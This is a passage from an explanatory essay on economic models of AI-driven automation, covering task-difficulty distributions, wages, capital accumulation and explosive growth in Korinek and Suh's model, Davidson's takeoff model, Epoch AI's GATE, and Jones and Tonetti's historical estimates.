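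By the same rule, explosive growth, which usually means growth above 30% a year, requires machines to take over the remaining tasks at a rate of at least 15% a year for as long as the explosion lasts, if σ = 0.5 and A is constant. At σ = 0.2 the required rate is 24%. A brief burst of automation can meet this condition for a few years. In a long tail with a low hazard rate, the frontier would have to move much faster to meet it. In the mixture's tail, it would have to gain 7.5 orders of magnitude a year.

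### Machines still have to be built

All these ceilings assume unlimited capital, and actual economies have to save and build. The automation share at which labour stops being scarce in Korinek and Suh's model, K/(K + L), corresponds to a capital stock per worker of

$$\frac{K}{L} = \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

When capital per worker is above this threshold, a worker earns more than a unit of capital does. At or below it, both earn A, and output is A(K + L). The threshold is 1 unit of capital per worker when 50% of tasks are automated, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, and it doesn't depend on σ.

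Approaching the output ceiling takes far more capital than crossing the threshold. At σ = 0.5, reaching half the ceiling requires $K/L = (\Phi/(1-\Phi))^2$, which is 81 when 90% of tasks are automated and 9,801 when 99% are. If automation advances quickly, the economy may spend decades building machines before the remaining hard tasks become the main constraint.

At σ = 0.5, labour's share of income also equals output as a fraction of the ceiling. With K = 1,000, workers earn 93% of income when machines can do 90% of tasks, but 9% when machines can do 99%. The wage is 86 at 90%, peaks at about 266 near 97%, returns to 86 at 99% and falls to 1 at 99.9%. Korinek and Suh find that wages rise and then fall in the same way for any fixed capital stock. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by leaving people with fewer tasks to do. In their example with ten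 times as much capital as labour and σ = 0.2, wages seem to grow exponentially until about 80% of tasks are automated, then drop by about 85%.

With more capital, wages peak at a higher share of automated tasks. At Korinek and Suh's starting values, the peak for a fixed capital stock works out to 58% automated, slightly below their starting point of 61%, so even the first step of further automation lowers wages unless capital also grows. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues less formally that automation could benefit workers, but only if machines vastly outperform them. In Korinek and Suh's model, where a machine is no better than a person at any one task, having many more machines has the same effect.

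In Korinek and colleagues' later model, wages also depend on how quickly capital responds. In their middle scenario, AI performs 12% of the economy's labour tasks by 2030. If investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at an unchanged return, wages would be about 5.5% higher than without AI. Under the baseline assumption that capital adjusts more slowly, wages are only 1.9% higher, because owners of scarce capital collect much of the gain. Wages rise in all three scenarios under that assumption, but they can fall if capital responds too slowly.

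For a Pareto distribution of difficulty, Korinek and Suh work out whether automation outpaces capital accumulation in the long run. The answer depends on how λg, the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, compares with two cut-offs, (A − ρ − δ)/η and (1 − σ)(A − ρ − δ)/η. Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is depreciation and η measures how strongly households prefer smooth consumption. Under their parameters, the cut-offs are 18% and 9% a year.

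| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Twice the rate of automation | Same as output |
| 9% to 18% | 18% | Twice the gap between 18% and the rate of automation |
| Above 18% | 18% | None: wages fall to A and stay there |

The tail sets the pace of growth only in the top row. In the other two rows, automation raises the ceiling faster than the economy can build capital, so investment sets the pace. The exponential distribution in the earlier example has a rate of 13.9% a year, which puts it in the middle row. Its ceiling rises 28% a year, but output would grow 18% and wages about 8%. In the printed proposition for this row, labour's share of income goes to one, but the proof gives zero, which must be right because wages grow more slowly than output.

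The exact cut-offs deserve little confidence because they depend on a long-run savings rate of 56% of output. Households choose this rate because capital earns a net return of 40% a year once machines can do nearly everything. In that state the economy grows at sA − δ, where s is the savings rate. If households saved 25% of output instead, growth would be 2.5% a year rather than 18%, and the cut-offs would fall to 2.5% and 1.25%. In this model, the economy might not grow very fast even with everything automated if people saved only as much as they do in many countries today.

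The basic model also lets firms move capital freely from one task to another. In an extension, Korinek and Suh treat computing hardware as capital that suits only newly automated tasks. When a large group of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, people at first continue to do them because the hardware doesn't exist yet. As firms add hardware, wages fall until the hardware has replaced everyone in those tasks. After that, more hardware raises wages, and the unusually high returns on hardware fall to match those on other capital. A sudden advance in AI could therefore take years to show up fully in output even without a long tail of hard tasks.

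### Four simulated paths

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with σ = 0.5 and the same starting economy, varying only how quickly the automation frontier moves through the remaining tasks.

| Scenario | Distribution of difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto, with 1% of remaining tasks automated a year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up |
| AGI in 20 years | Uniform in the logarithm, ending after 20 years | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation; long-run growth is 18% a year |
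| AGI in 5 years | Uniform in the logarithm, ending after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner and also settles at 18% |
| Bout of automation | Mixture of a bounded distribution and a Pareto tail | Wages collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The business-as-usual result follows from the hazard-rate rule, since 1% a year divided by 1 − 0.5 is 2% a year. In the 20-year scenario, the hazard rate rises as automation approaches the hardest task. After about nine years, the ceiling is rising faster than 18% a year, and capital becomes the tighter limit. The final tasks delay growth very little because this scenario has a hardest task but no long tail.

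A simple calculation also approximates the timing of the wage collapse. With 4.6 units of capital per worker at the start, labour stops being scarce once 82% of tasks are automated. In the five-year scenario, automation reaches that share after 2.7 years if capital stays constant, close to the three years in the simulation. The calculated starting wage is 1.40, and wages collapse to 0.5, a fall of about 64%.

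In the bout-of-automation scenario, machines rapidly take over most tasks, and labour becomes abundant relative to the capital available. Around year 9 the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to rise with output. Korinek and Suh give the remaining tail of tasks the same parameters as in the business-as-usual scenario, so by the hazard-rate rule growth must eventually return to about 2% a year. Output ends up on a much higher path, but the long tail prevents the acceleration from lasting. Someone who saw only the first few years might easily mistake them for the start of the five-year AGI scenario.

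In the abstract of their 2024 NBER working paper, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if automation proceeds "sufficiently slowly". Another version of the abstract requires the tail of hard tasks to be "sufficiently thick". With a Pareto distribution, these conditions are equivalent. The rate of automation is λg, so a thicker tail (a smaller λ) has the same effect as a slower frontier (a smaller g).

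The frontier's speed is a fixed input in all four scenarios, however expensive labour becomes. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, lydianottingham relays the objection that firms have an incentive to automate the remaining work as long as wages make up a large part of income. That would make business as usual hard to sustain.

A government could also create a long tail on purpose. Korinek and Suh consider tasks such as judging or ministering that a society might reserve for people after machines can do them. They calculate how a planner who cared only about wage growth would pace automation. In the 20-year scenario, this planner lets automation run at its natural pace until year 14 and slows it afterwards. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

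### Scarce land and automated research

Korinek and Suh model inputs that can't be built, such as land or minerals, as a fixed factor M. They raise the whole task formula to a power α and multiply it by $M^{1-\alpha}$. Each extra machine then has less land or fewer minerals to work with, so the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. Households stop adding to the capital stock once the return drops to ρ + δ.

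With a fixed factor, capital per worker can no longer grow without limit, so automation eventually passes the threshold at which labour stops being scarce, even if the tail is infinitely long. Wages then fall to the return on capital and, with A constant, output stagnates. In a simulation where the fixed factor earns 10% of output and machines take over a constant fraction of remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. The direction of this result is more reliable than the dates, which depend on the assumed rate of automation. If machines took over 1% of remaining tasks a year, they would do only about 69% of all tasks by year 25, and labour would still be scarce unless capital had fallen to half its starting level.

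Automating research works in the opposite direction, because it raises A and lifts the ceiling without any further automation of goods production. Korinek and Suh give research tasks their own difficulty distribution, Γ. They prove that output heads to infinity in finite time once

$$\frac{\Gamma(I)}{(1-\Phi(I))(1-\theta)} > 1$$

where θ here measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. With θ = 0 and 61% of goods tasks automated, automating 39% of research tasks would be enough.

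That condition is surprisingly easy to meet, but it depends on setting the elasticity of substitution to 1 in both goods production and research, so that no task is a bottleneck in either. With an elasticity below 1 in research, the same derivation as for goods would cap research effort at $(1-\Gamma)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ times the number of researchers, however much computing power they had. Physical tasks limit research in a similar way in Korinek and colleagues' later model. Even in its most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. They think this is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and covers only a few years.

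## How do compute-based models set the pace of automation?

In their AGI scenarios, Korinek and Suh assume that full automation takes either five or twenty years. Compute-based models instead estimate the timing from how much computation AI needs to do a given share of tasks and how quickly developers will obtain that much. Davidson built such a model in 2023, and Epoch AI released another, GATE, in 2025.

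In both models, the results depend heavily on the assumed spread of task difficulty. When Davidson varied each input in turn, the computation required for full automation had the largest effect on how long it takes to automate the last 80% of tasks, and the FLOP gap had the second largest. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE lists the same two inputs among the most important, along with the returns to hardware and software research.

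### Two thresholds and the gap between them

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP would produce AI that can do every cognitive task, while 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of them. The FLOP gap is the difference in effective compute between these two thresholds, here a factor of 10,000.

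Davidson defines cognitive tasks broadly, as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that relies on the brain, so even a plumber does many of them. AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The thresholds therefore include part of the cost test that other models treat separately. He admits that starting at 20% of tasks is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might account for 5% of tasks, and by the time AI can do 50%, it might already have transformed the economy.

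Nobody has measured the gap, so he pieces it together from indirect evidence:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | Scaling up the best systems 300 times, to 10²⁷ FLOP, would not reach 20% of tasks | Under 9 |
| Progress of language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
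| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points | 1 to 2 |
| Trouble with partial automation | Fitting AI into part of a job may take nearly as much capability as doing all of it | Smaller |
| Length of tasks | The hardest tasks may require training on month-long examples instead of ten-second ones | Over 5 |

Davidson settles on four, and considers anything from about one to eight plausible. (His summary also derives an upper bound of 7.5 by comparing 10³⁶ FLOP with an existing training run of 3 × 10²⁴. That comparison actually gives 11.5, so the bound of nine is the tighter one.)

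The brain-size argument is the weakest. It extrapolates from a small correlation, about five IQ points for a 10% larger brain, to a tenfold difference, a step Davidson himself calls heroic. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will be far better at some tasks than at others, which would widen the gap by letting fairly limited systems automate a lot of work early. Of the five arguments, only the one from task length is specifically about the hardest tasks, and it points to a wide gap.

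### From orders of magnitude to years

Davidson's first estimate of eight years assumed a steady speed. He replaces that assumption with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces it to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework for forecasting AI and to economic models of automation such as the one by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

At each step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks AI can do. It then adds AI's work to human work in chip research, software research and the wider economy. Better chips, better algorithms and higher output all allow a larger training run in the next step. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending grows much faster.

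| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at a steady speed | 8 |
| Simulation with human investment only | 12 |
| Simulation with AI's own contribution | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

AI's own contribution thus makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. The median of the varied simulations is lower still, partly because Davidson discards combinations of inputs that would imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This removes wide gaps more often than narrow ones, which lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The varied simulations also allow AI research to be easier to automate than other work.

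The simulated times vary widely around the median, with a tenth below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Lowering the median requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP cuts the median crossing time to 1.7 years. Davidson's personal estimate also has a median of three years, but he gives a 10% chance to less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance to more than 20. He widened the range because the simulation leaves out sudden jumps in capability, as well as delays in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks.

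Widening the gap between the compute required to automate 20% of tasks and the compute required to automate all of them can bring full automation forward, even though going from 20% to 100% takes longer. If the requirement for all tasks stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap means that AI can do the first 20% sooner and has longer to help with research. To represent a few exceptionally hard tasks, a user of the model has to raise the requirement for full automation and leave the easier thresholds where they are.

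### A problem with the lower thresholds

The Full Takeoff Model doesn't allow this without changes to its code. The code derives every threshold from the gap and the requirement for full automation. If u is one seventh of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, AI reaches 50% of tasks at 4u below the requirement for full automation, 20% at 7u below, 10% at 8.5u below and 5% at 9.5u below. The code fills in the values between these points with straight lines.

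Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than they had thought, but doesn't change their mind about the first 20%. They would raise the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude. The thresholds become:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Before (powers of ten) | After (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |
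| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 |
| 100% | 36 | 39 |

Raising the difficulty of the hardest tasks also lowers the difficulty of the easiest ones, so AI reaches 5% automation with about a twelfth of the computation, and investment takes off roughly two and a half years earlier. It's hard to see why learning that judges are difficult to replace should bring forward the automation of filing. One could defend the rule by arguing that if difficulty varies widely above 20% automation, it probably varies widely below 20% too. But that is an extra assumption, and it affects when investment takes off.

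If the 20% and 100% thresholds are four orders of magnitude apart, each order of magnitude adds about 17.5% of all tasks between the 20% and 50% thresholds and 21.9% between the 50% and 100% thresholds. The spacing therefore implies that tasks are slightly denser at the hard end, the opposite of a long tail.

### The automation rule in GATE

GATE covers physical as well as cognitive tasks and makes investment respond to the expected benefits of automation. Its rule for the automation share f has three inputs: the initial share f₀, the effective compute T needed for full automation, and the FLOP gap Δ in orders of magnitude. If C is the effective compute behind the best AI, then

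$$f(C)=\begin{cases} f_0 & C \le T/10^{\Delta}\\[4pt] f_0+(1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log_{10}C-\log_{10}T+\Delta}{\Delta} & T/10^{\Delta}<C\le T\\[4pt] 1 & C>T\end{cases}$$

The share stays at f₀ until C comes within Δ orders of magnitude of T, then rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and stops at 100%. Epoch AI uses these default inputs, along with one for how tasks combine:

| Input | Default | Permitted range |
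|---|---|---|
| Initial share, f₀ | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Requirement for full automation, T | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Gap, as a share of the distance from the largest run in early 2025 to T | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

*GATE* estimates the initial share of automated tasks by setting the other inputs to their defaults and finding the share at which the model's spending on computation matches actual spending. By the 2000s, that spending had reached roughly 0.1% of world output, which implies that computers did about 10% of tasks. The paper also cites a 2019 estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% on net between 1987 and 2017.

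This 10% isn't comparable with the 61% at which Korinek and Suh start their simulations, because they count every task done by capital. GATE counts only labour tasks that computation can take over, and puts ordinary machinery in a separate part of the production function. The 10% is inferred from the model's other assumptions, and no one has checked it against a list of tasks. It mainly serves to give computing power some economic value at the start of a simulation.

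The default for T comes from Cotra's biological anchors, which are guesses at what training would require, based on quantities such as the computation done by the human brain or by evolution. The highest permitted value of T is 100 million times the lowest.

The largest training run in early 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude short of T. Epoch AI set the gap between the point where automation starts to rise and T at 55% of that distance, or about 5.9 orders of magnitude. It chose 55% because several studies suggested that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. At the current rate, a decade adds about five orders of magnitude of computation, so automation should start to rise at around 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP.

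Epoch AI bases the lower end of the range on the views of researchers who expect rapid progress. It reasons that if two orders of magnitude could take AI from insignificance to automating half of the economy, four should be enough to automate all of it, and four is roughly 40% of eleven. But doubling from two to four is valid only if the harder half of tasks is spread out in the same way as the easier half, so the estimate for the hardest tasks rests, in effect, on the straight-line assumption.

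The size of the gap determines how much each order of magnitude achieves. With 10% of tasks automated at the start, the rule gives:

| FLOP gap | Share of tasks gained per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude to reach 50% | Orders of magnitude for the last 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 points | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 22.5 points | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 5.9 (default) | 15.2 points | 2.6 | 0.07 |
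| 8 | 11.3 points | 3.6 | 0.09 |

The distances are measured from the point at which automation starts to rise. Even with a gap of eight orders of magnitude, a frontier that gains half an order of magnitude a year passes the last 1% of tasks in about two months. Widening the gap slows the automation of easy and hard tasks in the same proportion, so it can't create a long tail.

### What a digital worker costs to run

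Training an AI system once is not enough to automate a task across the economy, because someone has to run enough copies to do the work. GATE measures this supply in "digital workers". The number on task i is the computation assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person for a year:

$$R_i=\max\left(1,\frac{f^{-1}(i)}{C_T}\right)^{m}\times 10^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1 i}$$

Here i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), C_T is the size of the largest training run, and f⁻¹(i) is the effective compute at which AI can first do the task. The second factor is the minimum runtime compute. With the default values γ₀ = 15 and γ₁ = 9, it rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest.

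Epoch AI bases the low figure on early software for recognising printed characters, one of the first tasks computers took over. For the high figure, it starts from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²² FLOP a year and adds one to two orders of magnitude because brains are efficient.

The initial supply of computation for running AI, 10²⁸ FLOP a year, could power ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, about 300 million on one of middling difficulty, and only 10,000 on the hardest. In GATE, hard tasks can therefore slow growth in a second way, because even when AI can do them, there is at first too little computation to run many digital workers on them.

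The first factor in the formula covers tasks slightly beyond the training of the best AI. A system can sometimes make up for less training by using more compute on each problem. With GATE's default exponent, m = 2, a task that needs ten times more training than the largest run takes 100 times more compute to perform. This multiplier can go up to 100,000, which makes up for 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. A training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is then enough for full automation, although the hardest tasks would initially take an extremely large amount of compute to perform. As training runs get larger, the extra compute is no longer needed.

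This trade-off probably deserves more evidence than it has. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer justification of it and noted that the largest models generally cost the most per unit of text. A larger model could still be cheaper for a whole task if it solves the problem more directly, but Golub wanted this explained explicitly.

### Growth in the simulations

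*GATE* combines human and digital workers across tasks with a CES formula whose parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of about 0.61 and lies roughly midway between the ρ values implied by economy-wide elasticity estimates of 0.45 and 0.87. Output depends on this combined labour, with a weight of 0.65, and on ordinary capital, with a weight of 0.35.

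A fictional planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the default simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected the remaining tasks to hold growth back for longer.

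In a rough calculation, the log-linear rule gives a hazard rate of about 0.22 per order of magnitude when machines can do 30% of tasks. If the frontier advances by half an order of magnitude a year, the output ceiling rises 27% a year when ordinary capital keeps pace and 18% a year when the capital stock is fixed. On the same assumptions, the ceiling's growth passes 30% a year once machines can do 36% of tasks in the first case and 58% in the second.

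These figures are close to the simulated ones. The match is partly luck, since the frontier speed is calculated within GATE and the supply of digital workers is limited. But the match suggests that the shape of the difficulty distribution accounts for much of the result.

To make the simulations less extreme, Potlogea and Ho switch on three frictions together:

- Research spending is only as effective as a tenth of the amount would normally be, to reflect the fact that companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries.
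- Investors initially see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks machines take over can't move to other tasks.

Growth is then 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. At GATE's elasticity, the ban on moving lowers the growth rate of the output ceiling by about 39%.

Investors' doubts about automation have a limited effect in GATE because the actual path always follows the most optimistic possibility they consider. Automation therefore continues past 30% whatever they believed, and once it does, they become certain that it will reach 100%. By the time AI can do 40% of tasks, they have no doubts left, though their earlier caution may have left the world with fewer chips. The simulation thus covers the effects of a mistaken fear that automation will stop, but not what would happen if it did stop.

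Potlogea and Ho don't treat the model's near-term numbers as forecasts, and they consider its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to be right. The model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Even when the model includes both the research friction and investors' doubts, AI investment starts at around 15% of output, and they can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower.

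*GATE* omits some factors that would slow growth. Epoch AI acknowledges in the launch post that the model lets software replace people in every task, including physical ones, without robots. The model also omits factors that would speed growth up, since general productivity never improves, even when AI could do the research. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand the direction of effects rather than their size.

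Golub's main concern was the fixed value of ρ. AI that now handles routine work for experienced professionals may later manage or replace them, so how much people and AI complement each other could change during the period the model covers. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks. If automation keeps creating work that AI can't yet do, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs, the list of remaining tasks will shrink more slowly than GATE's rule implies.

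The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was too conservative. He argued that it effectively leaves out AI that is much faster or better than people, and that even its 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than his median expectation. This is a serious objection to GATE's timing, because much more capable AI could speed up chip production and research. The model would still need an assumption about how difficult the hardest tasks are, but under any given assumption those tasks would be automated sooner.

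### Why the log-linear rule almost guarantees explosive growth

Potlogea and Ho report that making the bottlenecks between tasks much stronger usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration. They take this as a sign that economists overrate bottlenecks. Another possible explanation is that the model assumes automation follows a straight line, so the bottlenecks are removed on schedule.

With workers free to move and capital keeping pace, the hazard-rate rule for the growth of the output ceiling becomes

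$$\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{g}{D}$$

where g is the frontier's speed and D is the number of orders of magnitude left before full automation. The first factor is never below 1 for complementary tasks, even when σ is close to zero. D goes to zero, so the growth rate of the ceiling goes to infinity. At half an order of magnitude a year, it exceeds 30% for at least the last 1.7 orders of magnitude, however poorly tasks substitute for one another.

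A lower σ can therefore delay the acceleration in the ceiling but not prevent it. Preventing workers from moving weakens the effect without removing it. Actual output could still lag behind the ceiling if there were too few chips or other machines. But the usual argument for slow growth is that a few tasks might stay unautomated for a long time, and varying ρ doesn't test this because no task in GATE stays unautomated for long. The simulations support the narrower claim that bottlenecks won't prevent explosive growth if the difficulty of tasks has a known upper limit and tasks are spread evenly below it.

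*GATE* also assumes that every task can be automated given enough effective compute. The paper lists as a limitation that regulation might protect some occupations, such as lawyers and judges, but the model does not include such protection.

### How to give GATE a long tail

The simplest available change is to cap automation below 100%. Epoch AI says users can do this by making investors certain that the maximum is, for example, 80%, which also makes 80% the true maximum. It reports that results up to the cap are generally similar as long as the cap is high enough.

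With the default ρ, unlimited digital workers on 80% of tasks could raise the combined labour input to at most 59 times its level without automation. If automation stopped at 30%, the limit would be about 2.5 times. Growth would eventually fall to 0.25% a year, the assumed growth rate of the human workforce, because nothing else in the model could raise the limit.

A permanent stop is an extreme kind of tail, since it assumes that more capability never helps. To represent tasks that are very hard but not impossible, a user has to replace the function f itself. One option is to leave the default line unchanged up to 90% and give the last tenth of tasks an exponential tail:

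$$1-f = 0.1\,e^{-z/k}$$

Here z is the number of orders of magnitude gained since the 90% threshold, and k is the average extra difficulty of the tasks in the tail. The paths are identical until machines can do 90% of tasks, so the results quoted for 30%, 40% and 70% could stay much the same, apart from any changes the planner makes to investment in anticipation of the tail.

With k = 5, the hazard rate falls from 1.5 to 0.2 per order of magnitude when the frontier enters the tail. If the frontier advances half an order of magnitude a year, the output ceiling then rises about 25% a year, whereas under the default rule it rises 190% a year and accelerates. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks takes 23 years instead of a little over one. At the same speed, any k above about 4.2 keeps the ceiling's growth below 30% a year.

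However, the frontier might not be able to keep up that speed. GATE's default limits on hardware and software allow at most 2 × 10⁴² effective FLOP a year. With k = 5, reaching 99% would use that entire supply for about 350 years, even with the maximum help from longer running times. A tail of this kind could therefore slow growth in two ways, by spreading out the remaining tasks and by forcing the frontier to slow down before reaching them.

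In the formula for R_i, the minimum compute needed to run a task depends on the task's rank, so the minimum for the hardest task stays at 10²⁴ FLOP a year even if the new tail makes that task a trillion times harder to train for. A user who thinks such tasks also take more compute to perform would need to raise the minimums at the top of the ranking.

The way the model represents investors' beliefs also has to change. GATE's uncertainty option includes automation paths that look identical until one of them stops, but none that slow down without stopping. If a simulated investor knows in advance how long the tail of hard tasks is, the model will probably overstate how sensibly the world invests before reaching it.

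## What does past automation say about the tasks that remain?

GATE users can choose any shape for the hard tail of the task-difficulty distribution, because the model doesn't tie that choice to data. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is an attempt to infer the tail from history. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, estimate what share of American tasks machines had taken over at several dates since 1950, fit a curve to those shares, and extend the curve into the future.

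The paper has several versions, and the National Bureau of Economic Research released the latest on 23 November 2026. The March 2026 version describes the measurement, the fitted curve and the simulations in full. Comparing it with the others shows which results hold when the inputs change.

### Asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks essential to a sector. Each task had to be something people could do in principle and had to exist both in 1950 and today. In another prompt, they asked what percentage of each task machines were doing in various years. The automation share is the simple average of these percentages across tasks.

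For the US private business sector, the answers were:

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Remaining tasks automated each year since the previous date | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | – | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.6% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 1.9% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 1.7% | 42% |

These shares measure adoption, not capability. The estimated rate in the third column has barely changed in seven decades, which is consistent with the constant rate that Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed for convenience. If it stayed at its average of 1.7%, machines would do 90% of tasks around 2060 and 99% in the 2190s.

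Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and it has some visible flaws. The prompt they print for car manufacturing includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture prompt. The instructions for the task list also include a warning against neglecting tasks that are now fully mechanised. This is sensible, but it may tilt the list towards tasks machines have taken over, which would raise the measured rate. The March version gives no margin of error, though Jones and Tonetti planned to get one by repeating the exercise many times.

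### How much growth came from handing tasks to machines

The automation rate lets Jones and Tonetti split up the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain:

$$\text{TFP growth} = b + s_K\,d$$

Here b is baseline growth, which comes from people getting better at their tasks and from everything else that helps all tasks equally. The machines' lead, d, is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Capital's share of income, s_K, measures how much of the economy benefits from that lead.

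As in the model by Aghion and colleagues, crowding people into fewer tasks has the same effect as growth in labour's productivity of x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is the automation rate. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, crowding contributes 2.4 percentage points a year, slightly more than the 2.3% annual growth in labour's productivity in the data. Baseline growth is therefore at most −0.1% a year, and machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

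On these numbers, nearly all TFP growth since 1950 came from moving tasks to machines that kept improving. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. A firm automates a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the gain comes only in the years afterwards, as the machine improves.

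The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the paradox holds, the tasks left at the end will mostly be ones that people do easily. The simulations instead assume that people are equally productive at every task.

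### The Pareto tail in the fitted curve

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti need a rule for how well machines do each task. They rank tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and set a machine's productivity relative to a person's in proportion to

$$f(i)=\frac{(1-i)^{\mu}}{1+\mu_0(1-i)^{\mu}}+\bar f$$

New ideas raise this relative productivity by the same factor at every task. Let a, the machine advantage, be that factor multiplied by the ratio of wages to the cost of renting a machine. A firm automates task i once a·f(i) reaches 1. If $\bar f$ is zero, solving for the share of tasks left to people gives

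$$1-\beta=(a-\mu_0)^{-1/\mu}$$

where β is the automation share. As a grows, μ₀ stops mattering and the remaining share falls as $a^{-1/\mu}$, which is a Pareto tail with exponent 1/μ. Difficulty here is a matter of cost. A machine can do even a very hard task, but so badly that no firm would pay for it until machines improve or wages rise.

The March version lists μ as 3.46 and μ₀ as 3.93, but the labels are almost certainly swapped. In the model, capital's long-run share of income is 1/(μ(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.3, this is 0.36 if μ is 3.93, which matches the paper's stated figure, and 0.41 if μ is 3.46. The model's formula for the current capital share also fits the swapped labels. With 81% of tasks automated, it gives 37.1% if μ is 3.93, exactly the figure on the paper's charts, and about 42.5% if μ is 3.46. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, which used σ = 0.5, the listed μ of 5.43 does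 fit the stated share of 37%.

With μ at 3.93, the tail exponent is about 0.25, so a tenfold rise in machine advantage automates 44% of the remaining tasks. The fitted curve implies that machine advantage rose about 83-fold between 1950 and 2023. Automating 99% of tasks, up from 81%, would take a further rise of about 100,000-fold.

That extrapolation has little under it. Two parameters have to fit four dates, none with more than 81% of tasks automated, and the fit is loose. The curve implies capital shares of about 28%, 36%, 37% and 37%, while the actual ones were 35%, 33%, 33% and 42%. Rearranging the long-run formula also shows where the tail comes from:

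$$\frac{1}{\mu}=(1-\sigma)\,s_K^*$$

where $s_K^*$ is capital's long-run share. If that share is a little over a third and σ is 0.3, the exponent has to be about 0.25. So what the model implies about the hardest tasks comes mainly from how Americans have divided income between workers and owners of capital, plus the assumption that one formula covers both the tasks already automated and the rest. Neither involves looking at a hard task.

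### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

A simpler calculation needs no tail. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

This has the same form as the output ceiling when displaced workers can't move, but uses a share of GDP instead of a share of tasks. The table gives the multiple for software, cognitive work (which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labour income), and almost everything.

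| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

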